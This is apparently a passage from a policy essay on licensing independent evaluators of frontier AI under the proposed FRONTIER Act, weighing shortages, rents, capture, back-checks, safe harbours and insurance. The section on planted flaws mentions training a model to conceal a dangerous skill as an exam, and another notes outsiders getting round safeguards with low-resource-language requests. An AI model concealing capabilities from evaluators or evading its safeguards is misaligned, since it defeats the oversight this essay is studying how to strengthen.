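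Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as the work is done. The bill would require developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years. It doesn't list the records that a developer must make while training a model, so even an excellent IVO might be unable to examine some decisions because nobody recorded them.

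### The burden on developers

Industry opponents of mandatory audits object to their cost and disruption. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would face at least one compliance audit and two IVO reports a year, and would normally also send the government four summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. Outsiders would need access to confidential systems and time with the engineers who understand them. State laws could add to this work. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as part of a growing patchwork, passed despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

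The fees are a weak objection for the largest companies. If all the checks cost $20 million a year, the total over three years would be $60 million, or 0.6 percent of the $10 billion that a very large developer must have spent on AI in that time. The objection is stronger for a large developer near the lower threshold, which would need only the compliance audit but might have just over $50 million in revenue over three years. Delays and leaks could cost more than the fees. The bill allows confidentiality rules and security measures to limit leaks, but restrictions on taking notes or copying documents could make a compliance audit less thorough.

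Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would relieve developers of some of this burden by overriding state laws on outside audits, including Illinois's. The Illinois law lets developers comply through a federal law instead if a state agency finds the federal requirements, including audits, at least substantially equivalent. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit seems to follow the Illinois model closely enough to qualify. It is much more doubtful that self-certified evaluators would satisfy Illinois, but Anthropic's draft would not let the state decide.

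Nat Purser of AVERI, Brundage's organisation, argued that a federal law that overrides state laws should at least be able to evolve. In response to the wider criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints. It remains unclear whether Anthropic will accept a licence or any official standard for evaluators.

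## Which licensing failures would recur among AI evaluators

Licensing for AI evaluators could fail in five ways seen in older professions. Tests may fail to measure competence, the rules may exclude capable people, licence holders may overcharge, regulators may overlook bad work, and an interested group may take control of the regulator. How likely each failure is depends on how AI evaluation differs from medicine, law and accountancy.

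### How AI evaluation differs

Unlike patients, who usually know less than their doctors, an AI developer often knows more than its evaluator. Most expertise in frontier AI safety sits inside the companies that build the models (Fortune, August 2026), so a developer can usually tell a careful evaluator from a careless one without licensing. Outsiders need the protection of licensing, because a dangerous model could harm them and they have no say in who tests it. Company auditors and Gujarat's pollution auditors are therefore better guides than barbers or dental assistants, because their clients had reason to want a clean report and other people relied on it.

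Developers also control what evaluators work on. Nobody can gain experience testing an unreleased frontier model unless a developer gives them access to one, whereas bar examiners can set an examination without clients' permission.

Another difference should help regulators. A second team can rerun an automated test on the same version of a model to show whether the first attempt was competent, which isn't possible with a surgeon's operation. This requires the developer to keep that version available, and Brundage and colleagues report that companies sometimes change a model during an evaluation without telling the evaluators.

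AI agents already do part of the work, so a small team may get through more than one would expect for its size. But a licence certifies people's skill. If a team relies on an AI grader that misses certain flaws, the team may miss them too, however well its members did in the licensing examination.

### Tests that miss competence or go out of date

Examiners of American engineers typically took three years to update an exam. A written exam on how to test frontier models would very probably be out of date long before that. Brundage and colleagues likewise describe standards changing over years while AI capabilities change over months. They suggest keeping general goals fixed and the methods flexible.

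An examination could still cover topics that stay relevant, such as sampling, test questions that have leaked into training data, and conflicts of interest. The prediction that examinations will become outdated is therefore strong for questions about current methods but weak for questions about principles. American investment advisers whose examination gave more weight to rules and ethics later committed less misconduct, so what a test covers can affect conduct.

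Under the FRONTIER Act, an official would approve each applicant's plan instead of setting an examination. The official would have to revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete, which is a better safeguard against outdated methods than most professions have, provided someone notices that they are outdated. But a plan mainly shows how well an organisation can describe its work. Gujarat's pollution auditors also met strict requirements on paper, and many still filed false reports.

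Regulators could check the prediction by following candidates for two or three years. The prediction would be wrong if candidates who scored high on current methods later found more of the flaws that examiners had hidden in models than low scorers did, or if other teams could reproduce the high scorers' results more often.

### Excluding capable people

Many of the rules that shrank other professions looked reasonable. Medical schools began to require a high-school diploma that many Black students in the South had no chance to earn, and accountants had to pay for a fifth year of study. For AI evaluators, the equivalent is likely to be a rule on independence from the AI industry, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act. Many people with the right experience own shares in developers, and former employees can't always sell theirs quickly because several of the companies are private. Brundage and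 colleagues warn that excluding all these shareholders could leave too few auditors.

An invented example shows how two sensible rules can combine to create a shortage. Suppose five developers each need two reports a year, and each report takes eight specialists three months. The work required is

5 × 2 × 8 × ¼ = 20 person-years.

Sixty people can do this work. A conflict-of-interest rule excludes everyone with recent ties to any developer, which leaves 30. Of those, 60 percent pass an examination, which leaves 18. They can complete nine of the ten reports.

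| Rules | Licensed specialists | Licensed person-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules as described | 18 | 20 |
| No examination | 30 | 20 |
| Pass rate of 70 percent | 21 | 20 |
| People with ties barred only from assessing that developer | 36 | 20 |
| Two of the eight places on each team open to unlicensed people | 18 | 15 |
| One report a year from each developer | 18 | 10 |
| Second team repeats a fifth of the work | 18 | 24 |

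The conflict rule has the largest effect on supply. If it barred people only from assessing a company they had ties to, the number of licensed specialists would double. The drawback is that someone who has left one developer may hope to work for another. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task but don't lead audits.

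The totals also don't show possible shortages at particular times or in particular subjects. If all five developers needed their first reports in the same three months, the work would require 40 specialists at once, and the 18 could staff only two teams. If every report needed two biologists and only four of the 18 were biologists, those four could cover eight reports a year.

A pool of 60 is plausible. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but they work for the government. The field has probably grown since, and higher fees would attract more people.

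A shortage therefore seems likely in the first few years after a strict licensing law. It wouldn't happen if AI agents halved the human work on each report, because 18 specialists would then be more than enough. The prediction would also fail if licensed IVOs could take on new clients within a few weeks and still employed people from varied backgrounds, including some who had never worked for a developer or a well-known evaluator.

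### Rents for licence holders

A rent is income above what competition would allow. The rents of credit rating agencies are probably the closest precedent, because official rules created demand for their ratings while official recognition was hard to get. The FRONTIER Act would likewise require the largest developers to hire from a short list, so the first IVOs could charge high fees.

High fees seem likely at first but much less certain later, because a handful of very large companies can bargain harder than thousands of separate patients and could encourage new firms to apply. Brundage and colleagues estimated, with great uncertainty, that an audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more at their second level of assurance. If licensed reports that took similar work still cost $3 million five years after the law took effect, that would be good evidence of rents. A fall towards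 $1 million as new IVOs entered would be evidence against them.

Even $3 million is little to the largest developers, so competition's effect on quality matters more. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, a summary of a February 2026 workshop, predicts that competition among IVOs will drive "a race to the top on evaluations". That would happen only if buyers wanted thorough evaluations. Borrowers who could choose among rating agencies had a reason to prefer a generous one. Fathom also acknowledges that demand from industry isn't yet strong, which it attributes largely to a lack of visibility. If developers buy reports mainly because the law makes them, competition could just as easily reward leniency.

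### Weak discipline

Weak discipline is probably the most likely of the five failures. American medical boards often failed to act against doctors with long records of malpractice payments, even though patients and hospitals could complain. A developer is unlikely to complain that its IVO was too lenient. The public would see only redacted reports, and catastrophes are too rare to expose most lenient ones.

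Officials would be more reluctant to revoke a licence if there were few IVOs. If there were only three and one lost its licence, its clients might have nowhere to go. Regulators have faced a similar problem with the four big audit firms since Arthur Andersen collapsed. Milder penalties would help. The FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. House of Representatives published it, tells the Under Secretary to write rules on when an IVO must take corrective action or lose its licence, but it provides no fines for IVOs.

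The bill makes the lead partner answerable for each report. The partner must sign it and certify that it is accurate and that the IVO was qualified and had no conflicts of interest. But a partner who signs a misleading report could still move to another IVO, much as many American financial advisers found new jobs after misconduct.

The prediction would look wrong if officials suspended an IVO, or made it correct a report, before an accident exposed its mistake. An absence of penalties would be harder to interpret, because the IVOs might all be doing good work. Officials could find out only by having other teams repeat some of the assessments.

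### Capture by evaluators or by developers

Existing evaluators could control entry to their own field, as North Carolina's dentists did when they drove out cheaper teeth whiteners. The FRONTIER Act's expert panels on licences could give IVOs a similar opportunity. Groups that promote audits also have a stake in the outcome. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the funders of AVERI, which advocates frontier AI audits, included Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that could benefit from such audits. AVERI had also received donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from their executives. These interests don't make AVERI's proposals wrong, but they are a reason to have people without a stake decide who may compete.

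The closest warning about capture by developers comes from aviation. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees approve much of the company's work on the regulator's behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing was certifying 96 percent of the aircraft's parts itself, according to Brundage and colleagues. In internal surveys, 39 percent of these employees felt undue pressure from management and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

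IVO staff wouldn't be the developer's employees, but the developer would choose and pay the IVO. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises an OpenAI proposal because it would let developers retain their own auditors instead of using government-licensed evaluators. But the FRONTIER Act's licence wouldn't end evaluators' dependence on developers either.

Having so few clients makes it harder for an IVO to be independent. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of the firm's fees. An IVO that worked only for the five developers in the example would get at least 20 percent of its income from one of them. To serve all five and keep each below 15 percent, it would have to earn more than a quarter of its income elsewhere, or more than half if the limit were 10 percent.

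The FRONTIER Act would reduce developers' power to restrict an IVO's access. A developer that hired an IVO would have to give it prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing. The IVO's report would have to describe any important limits on its access. But the developer could still replace an IVO for being too thorough.

Capture by developers seems a greater danger than capture by evaluators. Developers have far more money than evaluators, and can offer them contracts, access and jobs. Capture by developers would also do more harm, because it could lead IVOs to declare a dangerous model safe, while capture by evaluators would mostly make reports scarce and expensive. A severe enough shortage could still be dangerous if developers released models that nobody had assessed. The two kinds of capture can also reinforce each other,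 because five developers can more easily influence a small group of evaluators protected from competition than a large and changing one.

Developers' contracts would provide a fairly direct test of their influence over evaluators. If IVOs that wrote harsh reports kept their clients as often as lenient ones did, and still got good access to models, developers would have less influence than argued here. Capture by evaluators would look unlikely if newcomers got licences quickly even when they competed with members of the expert panels.

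### Planted flaws and repeated assessments

Examiners could improve the entry test by hiding flaws for candidates to find. They could train a model to conceal a dangerous skill, or invent company records showing that managers skipped a required safety test. CREST's practical exams for penetration testers show that such tests are workable, but not that people who pass them do better work later.

The main objection to testing candidates on models with planted flaws is that they know there is something to find. Examiners could include some models with no planted flaw and deduct marks for false alarms. They would also need to change the tests often to guard against leaks. A harder problem is that examiners can plant only flaws they have thought of, while the most dangerous behaviour in a new model may be unfamiliar.

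Among safeguards on the work evaluators do once licensed, back-checks have the strongest evidence. In Gujarat, surprise repeat measurements were part of a reform that removed most of the false reports of compliance. The Under Secretary could order something similar under the FRONTIER Act. In the capacity example, repeating a fifth of the work would take four more person-years, a serious burden when evaluators are already scarce.

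Honest teams can also get different results. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 2 percent of attempts, and two teams each make 50 attempts. Each team has about a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one success. The chance that one team sees the danger and the other doesn't is

2 × 0.64 × 0.36 ≈ 46 percent.

A regulator that punished every disagreement would therefore punish many careful evaluators. It would do better to look for an IVO whose results are consistently more lenient than back-checks over many tests. Even that would miss errors that both teams make because they use the same tools, and it wouldn't settle disagreements about how much risk is acceptable.

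### Assigned auditors, pooled fees and outside boards

Gujarat's reform also stopped factories from choosing and paying their auditors. A plan published by Tech Policy Press would do much the same for AI by having a fund select and pay assessors. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards alternatives to developers paying their assessors, but the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both keep that arrangement.

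A developer could object that the fund might send a team without the right skills, or one that has just worked for a rival and might leak secrets. Assignment would also achieve little with only two IVOs, since developers would soon know both well. Whoever ran the fund would be an obvious target for lobbying. These objections are serious, but developers can also be wrong or self-interested about an evaluator's skills. The fund could let a developer reject one team for a stated reason and then assign another at random. Assignment has the best evidence of any remedy for capture by developers, though that evidence comes from pollution audits, which are much easier to score than AI safety evaluations.

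Who controls the licensing body is a separate problem. The outside board members that Brundage and colleagues want would make it harder for evaluators to exclude competitors, especially if they held a majority. Changes at the board that oversees American company auditors have shown that outside members wouldn't protect the body from politics. They may also depend on the staff or the industry to explain technical questions. The outside members could leave those questions to specialists and keep decisions about entry, fees and penalties for themselves. The FRONTIER Act has no such board and gives the licensing decisions to one appointed official.

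### Room for people without a licence

Letting unlicensed people fill limited roles would ease shortages with little downside. In the capacity example, opening two places on each team of eight to them turns a shortfall of two person-years into a surplus of three. However, a licensed firm might lend its name to a subcontractor who did all the important work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings. Signatures help only if someone occasionally checks whether the signer understood the work.

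Researchers outside the official system could also catch what licensed evaluators miss. Outsiders have often found ways around a released model's safeguards, for example by writing requests in languages with little training data. But developers' terms of service can forbid such tests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. It also describes a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to join the company's access programme.

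Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they work in good faith and follow rules on disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting such protection in March 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Longpre study found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection at the time, according to Stanford HAI's summary.

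The recent bills do little about this. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 review by disclose.io, found no protection for good-faith security research that uses a frontier model in any of the ten bills or in the FRONTIER Act. The review mostly concerns people who use AI to test other systems, but the same filters and account suspensions can affect people who test the AI itself. None of the bills makes researchers liable for anything, but developers, now under a duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks, may block more legitimate work because it looks suspicious.

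Developers can reasonably object that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or non-profits vet researchers, or giving people whose accounts a company has suspended a fair way to appeal. Vetting could become another informal licence that independent researchers struggle to get, so appeals seem to protect them better. Neither vetting nor appeals would help with unreleased models, which outsiders can't reach. After release, a safe harbour would give the public a check on licensed evaluators that doesn't depend on who holds the licence.

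### Expiry dates

A licensing law, an evaluator's licence or an assessment result can have an expiry date. An expiry date on the law would probably achieve little once evaluators depended on the law for their income, since most American licensing requirements have survived sunset laws.

An expiring licence looks more useful, and British penetration testers already have to requalify regularly to keep their titles. The FRONTIER Act sets no expiry date for an IVO's licence. It relies on an official to notice that the IVO's methods are obsolete, whereas renewal would make the IVO show that they still work. But renewal takes time and can become a formality, as it did when accountants shared answers to compulsory tests. If each of the 18 specialists spent three weeks a year requalifying, the country would lose about one person-year of work, half of what a report takes.

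Brundage and colleagues also want each certificate to name the model version and safeguards it covers, and to expire when these change significantly. This suits AI better than an annual certificate, but nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count. If every small update triggered a new assessment, evaluators would have no time for other work.

### Compulsory insurance

Another remedy is to require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes this instead of IVOs, which it argues have the wrong incentives when developers select and pay them. An insurer would have a reason to evaluate developers accurately, because it could lose its own money if it judged one too generously.

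*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) makes the most detailed case for relying on insurers. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he did the research before joining and without its funding. His example is nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers expected a serious incident about once every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had estimated once every 20,000 years. Insurers also inspected plants and rated their safety. AI may be easier to assess in one respect, because insurers can test a model by attacking it, which they can't do to a working reactor.

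Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, draw the opposite lesson from cyber insurance. Insurers had little data on past incidents, and a surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised them. Many relied on questionnaires and set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so better security earned little or no discount. They also kept their checks light to avoid losing clients to competitors, and IVOs would face the same pressure. Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently begun to scan clients' systems continuously and to insist on certain protections. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify what clients told it.

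Insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that it probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause if the law doesn't hold them responsible for it. Even with liability, an insurer pays for losses only up to the policy's limit. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. On average it saves society $50 million a year, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion saves only $500,000. If the safeguard costs $5 million a year, it is well worth it for society, but the insurer has no financial reason to insist on it.

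Large developers could also satisfy the requirement by insuring themselves through subsidiaries, which would provide no independent check. Trout prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer that the developers own together, so that no company controls it alone. Each developer would have some reason to watch the others, because one company's disaster could bring strict rules for all. But they would also share an interest in low premiums and light inspections.

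An insurer would still need people who can tell whether a model is dangerous. It would probably hire them from the same small pool as the IVOs, so compulsory insurance might improve evaluators' incentives without easing the shortage.
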